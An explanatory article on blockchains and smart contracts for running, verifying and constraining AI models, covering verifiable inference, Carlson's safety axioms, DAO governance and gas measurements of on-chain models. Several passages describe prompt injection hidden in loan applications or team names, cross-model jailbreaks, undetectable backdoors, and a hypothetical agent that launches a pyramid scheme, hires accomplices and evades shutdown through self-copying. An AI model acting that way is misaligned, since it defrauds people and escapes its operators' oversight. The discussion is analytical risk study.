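# Using blockchains and smart contracts to run and constrain AI systems

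## How blockchains work and where an AI model can fit in

A blockchain, or ledger, is a record that many computers keep together. They agree on its contents and repeat the same computations, so a person who distrusts any one of them can still rely on the record. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, used one for electronic cash. Later ledgers, the best known of which is Ethereum, also run programs called smart contracts, which can hold money and pay it out under fixed conditions.

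Researchers and companies have proposed using blockchains for two jobs in artificial intelligence (AI). One is to run an AI model, or prove that it ran as stated, without trusting a single operator. The other is to enforce rules on what the model's outputs can cause, such as which payments go through. So far there has been more enthusiasm than use. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), who work at universities and blockchain companies, concluded in their survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that meaningful integration of the two fields is still at a very early stage.

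### The ledger

Users change a ledger by sending transactions, which are messages such as "move 5 coins from my account to hers". The computers on the network, called nodes, collect transactions into blocks and add the blocks to the ledger one after another.

*Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains how blockchains use a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Under the common hash function SHA-256, the input "1" gives a fingerprint that starts with 6b86b2 and the input "2" gives one that starts with d4735e. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a fingerprint to the data, and finding two inputs with the same fingerprint would take about 2^128 attempts. Each block contains the fingerprint of the block before it, so altering an old entry changes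 that block's fingerprint and every later one, and other people can spot the mismatch.

A hash can also serve as a commitment. A company that publishes the hash of a model today has fixed which model it means, without revealing the model itself. If it later shows the file to an auditor, the auditor can hash the file and compare. (A short or guessable secret needs some random padding first, since an outsider could otherwise hash every candidate until one matched.)

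The other tool is the digital signature, which ties a transaction to an account. The account's owner signs with a private key, a secret number, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the transaction's exact bytes, but not who that was or whether they had stolen the key.

Signatures depend on certain mathematical problems staying hard to solve. In early December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell whether any ledger's signatures are affected. They described no immediate threat to the public and said that NIST's newer post-quantum standards are unaffected. A ledger with a broken signature scheme would have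 to switch to another. Yaga and colleagues point out that if a flaw is serious enough, the only solution may be a "hard fork", a change of rules that every node has to adopt.

The nodes also use a consensus protocol to agree on which block comes next. Sometimes two nodes publish competing blocks at the same moment. Many networks then keep whichever chain grows longer, so careful users wait for several more blocks before they treat a payment as settled. In proof-of-stake networks such as Ethereum, the nodes that propose and approve blocks (validators) must first lock up money (a stake) as a guarantee. If a validator demonstrably breaks the rules, the protocol confiscates some or all of its stake, a penalty called slashing.

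Yaga and colleagues object to the common practice of calling ledgers immutable. An attacker with more than half of the resources that go into producing blocks can replace recent ones. A community can also agree to change its ledger's history. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in an Ethereum contract called the DAO and took about 50 million dollars. The holders of ether, Ethereum's currency, voted on what to do, and a clear majority moved to a new version of the ledger that returned the money. The old version continued as Ethereum Classic. It is thus very hard for one operator to break a rule on a ledger, but much easier for a large majority of the network to set it aside.

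### Smart contracts and their limits

A smart contract is a program on the ledger. When someone calls it, it runs exactly as written, including any mistakes, as the DAO's code did. All the nodes that execute a contract must compute the same result, down to the last bit. If one node computed a balance of 100 and another computed 101, they could not agree on a common record.

AI models do not easily meet this requirement. They do most of their arithmetic in floating-point numbers, which a processor rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and combine them in an order that varies with the hardware and software. Two correct runs of the same model can therefore give slightly different results on different machines,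 and Allen and colleagues note that this sometimes happens on a single machine too.

Computation is also expensive because every validator repeats all of it. Ethereum measures the work in units called gas, and the caller pays for each unit. According to Ethereum's documentation page *Gas and fees*, a plain transfer of ether costs 21,000 gas. Putting a number into short-lived working memory costs 3 gas, while writing one new value to permanent storage costs 22,100. The page's example block has a limit of 60 million gas, enough for about 2,700 such storage writes if the block did nothing else. If a call runs out of gas midway, the network undoes the call's changes but keeps the fee.

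These figures will soon change. *Protocol Cluster Updates* (Corcoran, Wedderburn and Fredrik, 2026) reported that Ethereum's developers had settled on 200 million gas as a credible minimum for the block limit after the next upgrade, Glamsterdam. *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that the upgrade, which also reprices some operations, is due on a test network on December 15. Even so, a language model with a billion weights needs more than a billion multiplications for roughly each word it writes. Most designs therefore do the heavy work off-chain, meaning outside the ledger's own computations, and only a small check on-chain.

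A contract also cannot fetch a web page, because two nodes might receive different versions of it. Outside data has to come in through a transaction, and a service that supplies it is called an oracle. A common design uses a committee of servers that fetch the same data separately and combine their answers, which works as long as the dishonest members stay below some fraction, such as a third. An oracle can attest that a weather report came from a particular website, but if the report is wrong, the contract still acts on it.

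### Models and agents

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a body of examples. Running the trained model on an input to produce an output is called inference.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of a word. (Blockchain writers also call a coin a "token", but we call it a "crypto token" here.) The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and software then picks one, often partly at random. Fixing the random seed makes the choice repeatable, though the rounding differences remain.

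An AI agent is a model with tools. Software passes the model's outputs to a browser, a bank's interface or a crypto wallet, which acts on them. Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet only makes an agent's payments automatic, since the operator can still switch off the servers that the agent runs on. They disagree with companies that sell wallets for agents, which often say that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. An owner can keep an agent's money in a smart account, a ledger account controlled by a contract that blocks transactions outside its rules.

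### A loan, and three questions about it

Suppose a lender puts 50,000 dollars' worth of crypto tokens into a smart contract and wants a model to decide on small loans. An applicant asks for 1,000 dollars. The model reads her application off-chain and outputs "approve" or "refuse". If it outputs "approve", the contract releases the money. A real company called Qiro runs credit-risk models off-chain and posts proofs on a ledger so that investors can check which model produced a score.

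Three things can go wrong with the loan, and each calls for its own question.

1. Did the stated model run? The operator might have used a cheaper model, or typed "approve" by hand.
2. Is its output acceptable? The right model might have approved someone who will never repay.
3. Can an unacceptable output cause anything? A bad approval costs the lender 1,000 dollars if the contract pays out on it, and nothing if a rule in the contract blocks the payment.

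The answers are largely independent of one another. A lending decision can be terrible even with a flawless proof that the model ran. A limit of 1,000 dollars per loan holds whichever model ran, and even if none did. Allen and colleagues point out that proving exactly which weights produced an output does not establish that the model deserves trust. Even someone who can inspect the weights has no generally effective way to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone planted during training.

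### Four ways to get the output to the contract

Developers can put the model inside the contract, so that the nodes run the inference. This needs no separate proof, but gas restricts the method to small models or to ledgers with unusually large computing budgets. A zero-knowledge proof of inference (zkML) is a short mathematical proof that a committed model produced the output. The contract checks the proof without rerunning the model, and the weights or the input can stay secret, but making the proof takes far more computing than the inference. Under optimistic verification (opML), the contract accepts an operator's result unless someone challenges it within a set time. A challenge narrows the dispute to one step small enough to settle on-chain, and the party in the wrong loses its stake. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that signs a statement,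 called an attestation, about which program it ran. Checking the signature takes little computing, but users have to trust the chipmaker and anyone with physical access to the machine.

These are all forms of verifiable inference, which lets others check that a stated model produced a stated output from a stated input. The quality of that output and the effects it can have depend on other parts of the design.

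### What reaches the contract

The loan example can also use a zero-knowledge proof. Before the first application, the lender stores a hash of the model's weights and the limit of 1,000 dollars per loan in the contract. The applicant then sends a signed request, and an oracle can add a fact about her. For example, Allen and colleagues describe how a borrower can prove that her bank's website shows a credit score above 700 without revealing anything else on the page.

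The operator runs the model and submits the word "approve", the amount, a hash of the application and the proof. The application stays off the ledger because anyone can read the ledger. The contract then checks that the applicant's signature matches her account, that the proof matches both the hash of the weights and the hash of the application, and that the amount does not exceed 1,000 dollars. It can also check its own records, for instance to confirm that she has no other loan open. The contract transfers the money if every check passes; otherwise, the transaction has no effect.

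A contract can use only submitted bytes, signatures, proofs and the ledger's own records, so it has no access to the model's reasoning. As Allen and colleagues put it, blockchains make "transactions transparent, not reasoning". An operator could attach a written explanation from the model, but the contract would receive it as more bytes and could not verify that it matches what led to the answer.

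A dishonest applicant could forge a payslip or hide a line in her application that instructs the model to approve it. The proof would still pass, because the committed model did produce that output from that input.

The contract also does not detect anything that happens elsewhere. Its 1,000-dollar limit applies only to payments from the 50,000 dollars it holds. If the model is part of an agent, the agent could still promise the applicant a second loan by email or pay her from an ordinary bank account.

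Stakes somewhat extend what a contract can enforce. The lender could require the operator to lock up 5,000 dollars and lose it after a breach. But someone has to turn the breach into data that the contract can act on, such as an invalid proof or a repayment that fails to appear on the ledger by a certain date. To penalize the operator because "the model was careless", the lender would have to appoint a person or a committee to judge carelessness and report the verdict, and the penalty would depend on their judgment.

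### What different kinds of evidence can show

Claims about these systems rest on four kinds of evidence, which differ a good deal in what they can settle.

Arguments and formal results have the widest scope. A theorem can cover every possible input, which no test can do, but it holds only under its assumptions. The security proof behind a zero-knowledge system typically establishes that nobody with realistic computing power can forge a proof if certain mathematical problems are hard. It does not establish the price of producing a proof or rule out programming errors in the software people use. Less formal arguments are good at exposing faulty inferences, such as concluding that an answer is sound because a particular model ran, but they seldom establish how often things go wrong.

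Measurements of working systems show how much time, gas, memory and money a method takes for a particular model on particular hardware. They can establish whether the method is practical for a model of that size, but they go out of date quickly, and teams that measure their own systems usually choose models that suit those systems. A fast, cheap proof also doesn't show that the model's decisions were good.

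The best evidence of a rule's effect is a controlled test, in which researchers run the same agents on the same tasks with and without the rule. If the agents overspend in only one condition, the rule probably caused the difference. The result covers only the attacks the researchers thought to try, and few researchers try as hard as a thief who could steal millions of dollars.

Deployed systems face real thieves. The loss of 50 million dollars from the DAO revealed a flaw that its builders had missed, under conditions that nobody would have set up as a test. But a deployment rarely has a comparison group, and attacks that a rule deterred leave no record. Public ledgers make it easier to count the money that left an account. When an AI model was involved, it is often harder to find out why the money left, because the prompt and the inference usually stayed off-chain.

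## Proposals and arguments: what on-chain rules are supposed to bind

The idea of controlling AI systems with smart contracts predates Ethereum's 2015 launch. Omohundro (2014), in *Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence*, called smart contracts "a natural way to impose legal and safety constraints" on automated systems. He had in mind self-driving cars that must follow the rules of the road, businesses without human managers that must follow securities laws, and automated markets that must collect the right taxes.

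He also saw that a contract needs precise terms. If a farmer buys insurance against bad weather, the contract has to determine whether the weather was bad enough for a payout. He expected AI systems to help by translating sensor readings into terms a contract could use. A contract that constrained one AI system might then depend on another to report what the first had done.

### Eleven axioms for safe AI

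*Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (Carlson, 2019) turned the idea into a detailed scheme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that exceeds human abilities in all areas. Carlson went through published lists of ways AI could become dangerous, asked what would block each one, and collected the answers as eleven "axioms", which are closer to design requirements than to mathematical axioms. The last column of the table adds what must be true outside the ledger for each axiom to work.

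| Axiom | What goes wrong without it, according to Carlson | What has to hold off-chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People get AGI technology only under a market licence | Malicious people use it freely | Nobody runs an unlicensed copy |
| 2. The ledger stores the system's ethics in public view | Users cannot tell whether a system has safeguards | The system acts on the stored text |
| 3. The ledger stores a morality of no force or fraud | Dangerous technology reaches those who use force or fraud | Somebody can recognise force and fraud |
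| 4. A control structure has these values at its root | The system acts against the values | Every decision passes through the structure |
| 5. Each hardware and software component has a unique ID | Nobody can restrict a component or trace a failure to it | The component matches its ID |
| 6. Each component carries data and code for checking its own set-up | Faulty modules keep running | The component obeys a shutdown order |
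| 7. People and machines prove their identity | An AI impersonates a president or a banker | The first identity check was right |
| 8. Smart contracts enforce the terms | Enforcement is too slow for the AI | The contracts receive true reports |
| 9. Key software runs as decentralised applications | People or AIs hack it more easily | Nobody keeps a usable copy |
| 10. The ledger keeps an audit trail of component use | Nobody can track misuse reliably | The trail includes every use |
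| 11. Suppliers can jointly refuse resources to a bad system | A criminal AGI gets resources more easily | Suppliers honour the refusal |

The parts would work together roughly like this. An operator wants to run a module that lets an AI rewrite its own code. The module's ID points to a smart contract, which checks the operator's identity and licence, and confirms that the system has registered the required ethics. If the checks pass, the contract activates the module and logs the use. If any party to the arrangement later detects a breach, the module shuts down. Carlson calls such a mechanism a "deadman switch" and compares it to cell division, where a cell cannot enter its next stage until it has passed certain tests.

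Carlson argues for automating this process because a hostile AGI might arise within a fraction of a second, and later generations might replace one another just as quickly, leaving people no time to review the changes. Each new generation would therefore have to license key components from the one before it. Many AGIs (500 in the example) would have to agree before the ledger unlocked the next generation's technology, making it harder for a rogue AI to give itself permission.

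### From a fixed rule to an obedient system

Storing the rule "do not defraud anyone" on a ledger that nobody can alter protects only the rule's wording. For an AI system to obey the rule, the running system must be the one that registered it, and the rule must influence the system's decisions. Otherwise, a contract must receive evidence of the fraud in a form it can check, and it must control something the system needs.

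Writing a language model's principles to a ledger does not by itself constrain the model. If its weights and prompts stay the same, so does its behaviour. A developer could train the model on the principles or include them in every prompt, which may well help, but it would help just as much if the principles came from an ordinary file.

Carlson tries to close the gap with the fourth axiom, under which a control system would derive every action from stated values by logic. Carlson admits that this is an ideal. Today's language models do not work this way. Their behaviour comes from billions of weights, and nobody can locate a set of values in those weights from which the behaviour follows. The fourth axiom therefore assumes much of what the scheme sets out to achieve.

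The scheme works better where the ledger controls something the AI needs. A contract that holds money can withhold it, whatever the model's values are. Carlson also proposes a special crypto token for buying server time, which could be used to deny credit to systems that broke safety agreements and to flag requests that grew exponentially. These controls work only if an AI can't get around them, and Carlson's own examples suggest that it often could. Carlson notes that Newton and Leibniz found calculus ten years apart, and that the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, to show that inventions tend to arrive sooner or later whoever makes them. By the same reasoning, an AGI that could not license the next algorithm might invent it. It might also pay for servers with ordinary money.

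Anyone can read an ordinary public ledger, so designers who wanted to lock software on one would have to encrypt it and give the key to a committee or to secure hardware. Once a system had decrypted a working copy, the contract could not take it back.

The speed argument is also weaker than it looks, because Ethereum adds a block only about every 12 seconds, so a contract there could not step in between two events a fraction of a second apart. The deadman switch avoids this problem by defaulting to "off" and making the AI wait, which allows the ledger to be slow. But something next to the AI has to hold it back while it waits, and a developer who skipped the wait would get ahead of one who didn't.

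The value of the committee of 500 AGIs depends on whether its members make mistakes independently. If each member had a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous successor, independently of the others, the chance that at least half would do so would be less than one in 10^110. If they all shared the same flaw, the chance would be 10 percent. Allen and colleagues point out that different AI models tend to fail in similar ways. For instance, prompts that defeat one model's safeguards can work on others.

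Carlson describes the axioms as necessary and sufficient but concedes that they do not seem to solve the case of a single dominant AGI, which the committee is meant to address. Carlson also concedes that they may not stop a system that manipulates people without defrauding them. Carlson uses "ensuring" safety to mean reducing the probability of danger as far as possible, and thinks that any set of safety measures would also need extensive simulation. The argument for necessity is a list of what goes wrong when each axiom is missing. Some entries mention only a "lessened ability" to do something, which makes an axiom useful but not necessary. The argument for sufficiency covers, at most, the dangers on the lists that Carlson started from. Two years later, in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, Carlson wrote that methods to prove AGI safety were lacking and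 turned to probabilistic proofs, in which random challenges make a checker increasingly confident of a claim.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) generalise smart contracts to "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks an action against a formal rule before the action happens. A graphics processor would not run uncertified code, and a DNA synthesiser would not work without a proof of safety. This puts the check in the device itself, which a ledger cannot control. The plan has demanding requirements, including precise definitions of safety and a worldwide hardware standard. They also expect that most of the powerful programs running under such rules would not be neural networks, so the plan does not carry over directly to today's models.

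*The Two Boundaries* (2026) states a condition that applies to all of these designs: every action an AI system takes in the world must pass through the boundary where the rules apply. It adds that a system can meet this condition and still enforce a bad policy. The loan contract described earlier meets the condition only for payments from its own 50,000 dollars.

### Contracts that ask a model

Carlson and Omohundro wanted fixed rules to govern AI. *AI-Powered Ethereum*, Eternal AI's proposal on Ethereum's research forum, would instead replace fixed rules with AI. In a fantasy sports league, for example, an ordinary contract would need a long list of conditions to determine who won a match. The proposed kind would send a language model a prompt about the two teams and act on the answer. In other examples, a wallet uses a model to check whether a payment looks suspicious, and an organisation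 lets a model approve or reject its members' proposals.

A contract would assign each prompt at random to several computers, whose owners have staked the project's crypto token. The first to return a valid output would earn a reward, and the others would check that output so the system could penalise cheats. The project adapts openly available models so they give the same result on every machine. It also stores the prompts, or hashes that point to them, so outsiders can rerun the prompts.

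All of this helps establish that the model ran as stated. But if ten computers run the same model on the same prompt and get the same answer, they also repeat the model's mistakes. A model is also less predictable than a fixed rule. Anyone who can read code can work out what a fixed rule will do with a given input, but they would have to run a model to find out. A player who can name his own team might hide an instruction to the model in the name.

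The proposal doesn't measure how often the model decides correctly. That may not matter much for a fantasy league, but the wallet has no other check to stop an attacker who fools the model. Adding a fixed spending limit would contain most of the damage, but Eternal AI considers rules of that kind too rigid.

### Records, proofs and trust

Allen and colleagues, in the survey edited by Giulia Fanti and Ari Juels, argue that recording a model's training data and outputs on a ledger does not make the model trustworthy, although blockchain companies often suggest that it does. An entry that reads "model X received input Y and produced output Z" shows only that someone wrote those words at a certain time. The operator may have run another model, or none at all. A cryptographic proof or a hardware attestation could rule that out, but X might still be a bad model.

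Records of training have similar weaknesses. A list of data on a ledger does not prove that the developer used exactly that data. Even with an accurate list, we could not tell how the model behaves, because the training procedure matters too. And since training usually involves randomness, an outsider who repeats it will generally get different weights.

The same survey uses an example from photography to show that a ledger can permanently record a valid signature for an AI-generated image. Some cameras sign the pictures they take, and some projects log these signatures to help people distinguish real photographs from AI-generated images. Anyone can get an AI-generated image signed by displaying it on a good monitor and photographing the screen with such a camera.

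Each of these objections describes a case where the record is in order but the conclusion is false, and one such case refutes the claim that a record guarantees trust. A public record may still make developers more careful, since a false entry stays there for an investigator to find, but we can't determine how much more careful from argument alone.

### Votes on-chain, weights off-chain

Some people want to use ledgers to decide how an AI model should behave. They usually propose doing this through a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a community organised around smart contracts that makes decisions by voting. Members' voting power normally depends on how many crypto tokens they hold, so the richest members have the most power.

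One attempt to fix this is quadratic voting, which gives each holder votes equal to the square root of the number of crypto tokens they hold. Someone with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes. But if she divides them equally among 100 accounts, each account gets 10 votes, and she has 1,000. In general, splitting a holding equally among k accounts multiplies its votes by √k. The method therefore needs a reliable way to tell people apart, and public ledgers do not have one built in. Allen and colleagues add that people can buy votes and that low turnout lets a minority take control.

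AI companies have also tried public input without ledgers. In a project involving Anthropic, members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a model. A model trained on those principles showed less social bias than one trained on the standard set. Even so, Allen and colleagues found no meaningful adoption of such methods and doubt that companies have much incentive to give up control. Bittensor, a blockchain network for training AI, uses votes weighted by crypto tokens to run its subnetworks and distribute rewards. Modulus Labs and Giza are exploring DAOs for networks that run models, but the votes would cover technical settings, not the models themselves.

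If a DAO votes to lower a fee in its own contract, the contract can carry out the decision immediately. But the ledger can only record a vote that a model should stop giving medical advice. Somebody still has to retrain the model, whose weights are on the developer's servers, and put the new version into service.

Allen and colleagues suggest closing this gap with a financial penalty. A developer would lock up a stake, the community would vote on how to train the model, and the developer would have to submit a proof that the training followed the vote. If the developer failed to submit a valid proof, the contract would slash the stake.

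The contract only has to check a proof and a deadline, which is much easier than producing the proof. The randomness of training is one obstacle, although a developer could fix the random seeds and the order of the arithmetic in advance. Scale is a bigger obstacle, because existing methods of verifiable training lag far behind what state-of-the-art models would require, according to the survey. A contract that required a proof for such a model today would slash honest developers as well as dishonest ones.

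Verifiable training would not be enough by itself. A proof could show that the developer followed the training procedure, but the procedure might not produce the behaviour the voters wanted. The developer could also train one model for the proof and serve another to customers, so the contract would need verifiable inference too. The stake also has to be large enough, because 10 million dollars will not deter a developer who stands to gain 50 million by breaking the rules.

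### What ledgers do well

The case for ledgers is more convincing when the task is to keep a record, accept every valid transaction, or pay out on a condition that a program can check.

Besides fixing a model's identity with a hash, a ledger can hold a dated history of the principles a community chose for its model, and nobody can change that history without being noticed. Web browsers already rely on a similar system, certificate transparency, which records the certificates that identify websites in public append-only logs. Those logs are not blockchains, so a company that only wants a tamper-evident record may not need a blockchain.

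Censorship resistance, which means that nobody can keep a valid transaction off the ledger for long, is harder to replace. The owner of an ordinary database can always refuse an entry. An auditor could use a ledger to publish the hash of a report that an AI company would like to suppress. Allen and colleagues note that a ledger can also process an AI agent's payments exactly like a person's, whereas a bank might block them.

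Automatic settlement may suit AI agents particularly well. Allen and colleagues observe that human business depends on many unwritten rules, backed by the threat of lawsuits and lost reputations. They expect AI agents to respond less to such pressures, which makes explicit rules and automatic penalties more attractive. For example, if one agent orders a calculation from another, a contract can hold the payment until it receives a valid proof of the result. This argument works well for tasks that a program can check, but it is much weaker for a task such as "write a fair summary", where the contract cannot check what the parties are likely to dispute. Ordinary payment companies can also automate payments, and the survey calls for the blockchain industry to show with numbers where its systems do better.

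### When nobody can switch it off

The properties that protect a rule from interference can also protect a harmful program. Kolber (2018), in *How Blockchains Increase Artificial Responsibility*, used "artificial responsibility" for control over important matters that people hand to machines and cannot easily veto or take back. In his view, a machine can be dangerous in this way without being intelligent. The DAO of 2016 was not intelligent, but it had raised 160 million dollars, and nobody had the authority to recover the money that an attacker took. Some purists opposed the effort to recover it, arguing that the attacker had only done what the code allowed.

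Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, extend the worry to AI agents. They imagine that an owner tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract could keep taking people's money after the owner shut the agent down, and investigators might be unable to work out who or what created it, since accounts on a ledger carry no names. The agent could also hire accomplices through a second contract that paid them automatically, so they would not have to trust their employer or know that it was an AI. Mistakes are a problem too, because a payment on a ledger is hard to reverse, and agents have already sent large sums by accident.

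AI could also let contracts pay for more kinds of crime. In an example from Allen and colleagues, a "rogue" contract offers a bounty for vandalising the Washington Monument. The vandal first sends the contract a commitment to some odd detail of his plan, such as a red balloon. Afterwards he reveals the detail, a language model checks whether news reports mention a red balloon at the scene, and the contract pays him. Without the model, the contract could not interpret the news. The company that runs the model could refuse to answer, but a question about a balloon in a news story looks innocent. The survey therefore suggests that oracles should give the model the contract's code along with the question. Criminals could respond by setting up their own oracle.

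Whether anyone can stop the agent itself is a separate question, which tends to get confused because "autonomous" has two meanings. In AI, the word usually describes a system that acts on what it has perceived and learned, which Allen and colleagues call "intelligence autonomy". Applied to a smart contract, it means that outsiders cannot easily tamper with the program or shut it down, which they call "execution autonomy". They argue that a wallet gives an agent neither, because it only automates payments and the operator can still turn off the server.

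An agent becomes hard to shut down when it also runs somewhere that no single operator controls. Marino and Juels mention a partnership between the ElizaOS and Oasis projects that lets developers run agents on a decentralised network of trusted hardware. An agent that had copies on many of these machines, held its own keys and earned enough to pay for its hosting would come close to what Allen and colleagues call an unstoppable autonomous agent. Allen and colleagues cite one experiment in which models made working copies of themselves on the same machine, and another in which the models tested could not complete every step of spreading to outside servers, partly because of identity checks.

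It is also unclear who would be legally responsible. US guidance from 2013 treats businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who merely use it. Allen and colleagues ask who the operator is when an agent holds its own keys and runs its own services. Omohundro (2015) had already called for extending the legal code to smart contracts and autonomous entities.

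These scenarios show that certain harms are possible and which conditions they depend on, but not how likely the harms are or whether ledgers will make AI systems easier or harder to control overall. Answering those questions requires testing, for example, how often agents try to launch fraudulent contracts when they get the chance. Marino and Juels, who describe their work as a position paper, call for such tests before developers give agents access to crypto.

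They also acknowledge that ledgers are easier to interfere with in practice than in theory. Circle and Tether, which issue the leading dollar-pegged crypto tokens, can freeze them. Many exchanges that convert crypto into ordinary money have to identify their customers. Some contracts contain an "escape hatch" that lets someone change or stop them. The defences Marino and Juels suggest often build on such ways to interfere. They include kill switches for contracts that agents launch, accounts that need a human signature and payments that someone can reverse.

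A kill switch that lets someone change contracts could stop an agent's pyramid scheme, but that person could also raise a loan contract's limit from 1,000 dollars to a million. Everyone else would have to trust them, which the ledger was meant to avoid. Requiring several people to sign would spread the power but slow an emergency stop. Designers can avoid part of the problem by letting the key holder pause payments or lower a limit, but never raise one. Even then, someone who stole the key could freeze honest users' money and demand a ransom to release it.

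## Measurements: running a model inside a smart contract

A model inside a contract needs no separate proof that it ran, but every node has to repeat the work. A contract on 13 nodes uses 13 times as much computing as a single machine, and Ethereum has thousands of nodes. *AZR*, a paper on ways to check AI outputs with less computing, calls this kind of repetition infeasible for AI inference on Ethereum. That is true of language models, but some much smaller models run there.

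Storage requirements alone rule out running a language model in an Ethereum smart contract. Each value in Ethereum's permanent storage holds 32 bytes, so a model with half a billion one-byte weights would fill about 15.6 million values. At 22,100 gas each, writing them would take about 345 billion gas. Just storing the weights would therefore fill every 60-million-gas block for 19 hours.

### Small models on Ethereum

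Kurtulmus and Daniel built an Ethereum contract for buying a trained model (*Trustless Machine Learning Contracts*, 2018). An organiser deposits a reward and commits to a dataset by storing hashes of small groups of examples. The contract then uses the hashes of recent blocks to pick which groups are for training, which makes it hard for the organiser to save misleading examples for the test. Competitors train their models off-chain and upload the weights. The organiser then reveals the test examples, and the contract runs the submitted neural networks on them and pays the reward to the competitor with the best one. If the organiser refuses to reveal the test examples, the contract scores the models on the training data so that someone still gets paid.

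Ethereum's virtual machine has no floating-point numbers, so Kurtulmus and Daniel had to use scaled whole numbers in the network. They also avoided functions that need exponentials. Blocks were then limited to about 8 million gas, and scoring all the submissions in one call might have exceeded that, so they had each competitor call the contract to score their own model.

Storing MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits that takes up about 11.6 megabytes, was estimated to cost 302,500 dollars at January 2018 prices. This estimate was too high because the test contract wrote one byte at a time and used about 6 million gas per kilobyte. Packing 32 bytes into each value would take about 707,000 gas per kilobyte at today's rate, less than an eighth as much. Storing most datasets would still be far too expensive.

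Alhaidari, Palanisamy and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation*, put small classifiers into Ethereum contracts to detect thefts. A financial contract would use the classifier to check each incoming transaction and block suspicious ones. The researchers gathered 298 real exploits, which had caused $3.74 billion in losses, to train and test the models.

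A linear model, which adds up weighted features of the transaction, used 57,603 gas per decision, or about 18 cents at the assumed prices. Two small convolutional networks used 143,647 gas (49 cents) and 506,397 gas (1.77 dollars). For the 1,000-dollar loan described earlier, 18 cents would be a trivial cost.

Training happens on a cheaper second network that settles on Ethereum. Anyone can stake money and propose an update to the model. The system accepts the update only if it improves at least one measure of performance on a public benchmark and worsens none of the others.

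The on-chain models matched their off-chain versions bit for bit, and Alhaidari and colleagues also proved this formally. An earlier design that they cite dropped from 86 to 81 percent accuracy when it was moved on-chain, and took almost 74 million gas to deploy.

An exact copy of a model can still make mistakes. One of their networks caught over 97 percent of the attacks in the test and had an F1 score of 82 percent, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Together, these figures imply that only about 71 percent of its alarms were correct, so if a contract had blocked every transaction it flagged, about 29 percent of the blocked transactions would have been harmless.

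Such a model can also be run for free. *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (2019) points out that Ethereum charges nothing to run a contract's code if the call writes nothing to the ledger. But then only one node runs the model, and the other nodes have not agreed on its answer. Free calls also let a thief test a planned transaction on the public classifier as many times as she likes and submit only a version that passes.

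### Images and faces on the Internet Computer

The Internet Computer is a ledger built for heavier programs. It runs contracts, called canisters, on separate groups of nodes called subnets. *Enabling Bitcoin Smart Contracts on the Internet Computer* (2025) describes how the nodes in each subnet all run the same contracts and agree on the order of messages. A standard subnet has 13 nodes, so a computation is repeated far fewer times than on Ethereum, but users have to trust a smaller group. The subnet's guarantees hold as long as fewer than a third of its nodes misbehave, or at most four of the 13.

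In 2024 DFINITY, the foundation that develops the Internet Computer, demonstrated image recognition inside a contract. DFINITY's *Image classification sample* uses MobileNet, a compact neural network designed for phones. A user uploads a picture, and the contract returns the most likely labels for it. One classification took about 24 billion instructions and ten seconds. The Internet Computer split this work over several rounds of consensus to avoid holding up other contracts. At current fees, that many instructions cost about 3 cents. CoinGape's *Internet Computer Teases Latest Evolution in AI Smart Contract Engine* reported that DFINITY soon made floating-point instructions ten times faster and the classification more than three times faster.

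DFINITY's *ICP face recognition* uses two networks. One finds the face in a photo, and the other turns the face into a list of numbers that a program can compare with the lists for other photos. The networks were too large to fit in the contract's program file, so developers had to upload them separately in chunks.

### The instruction budget

A language model is a harder case because it has to go through nearly all of its weights again for each token. According to the Internet Computer's *Resource limits* page, a contract can execute at most 40 billion instructions per call that changes the ledger. In July 2026, Aerni, Fluck and Becker, in *On-chain LLM inference under instruction budgets, measured live on ICP mainnet*, worked out how many tokens fit into that budget:

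tokens per call ≈ B / (α × 2P)

B is the budget and P is the number of parameters (the model's weights). Producing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the formula uses 2P. α is the number of instructions the software executes for each of these operations. Across 11 models from eight families, α was about 1.53. When Aerni and colleagues left one architecture out of the fit and used the others to predict its speed, their predictions were off by 7.7 percent on average.

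For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the formula gives 40 billion / (1.53 × 1 billion), or about 26 tokens per call. For 8 billion parameters it gives about 1.6, though a model that size may not fit into memory.

The value of α depends on the software. Aerni and colleagues ran the 0.5-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 on two versions of the program llama.cpp, with identical weights and the same budget. One version produced 10 tokens per call, an α of about 4, and the other produced 29, an α of about 1.4. The faster version used instructions that process several numbers at once for the multiplications, which make up most of the computation.

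The maintainer of the slower version replied in the same forum thread and within an hour had traced the gap to a line of code. The slower version used an older copy of llama.cpp, which lacked the fast instructions for this type of weight. After upgrading it, the maintainer measured 28 tokens per call on the live network and released the new version. This is good evidence because the maintainer had good reason to look for a mistake in the comparison. However, it confirms the cause of the gap for only one model and does not test the formula on the other ten.

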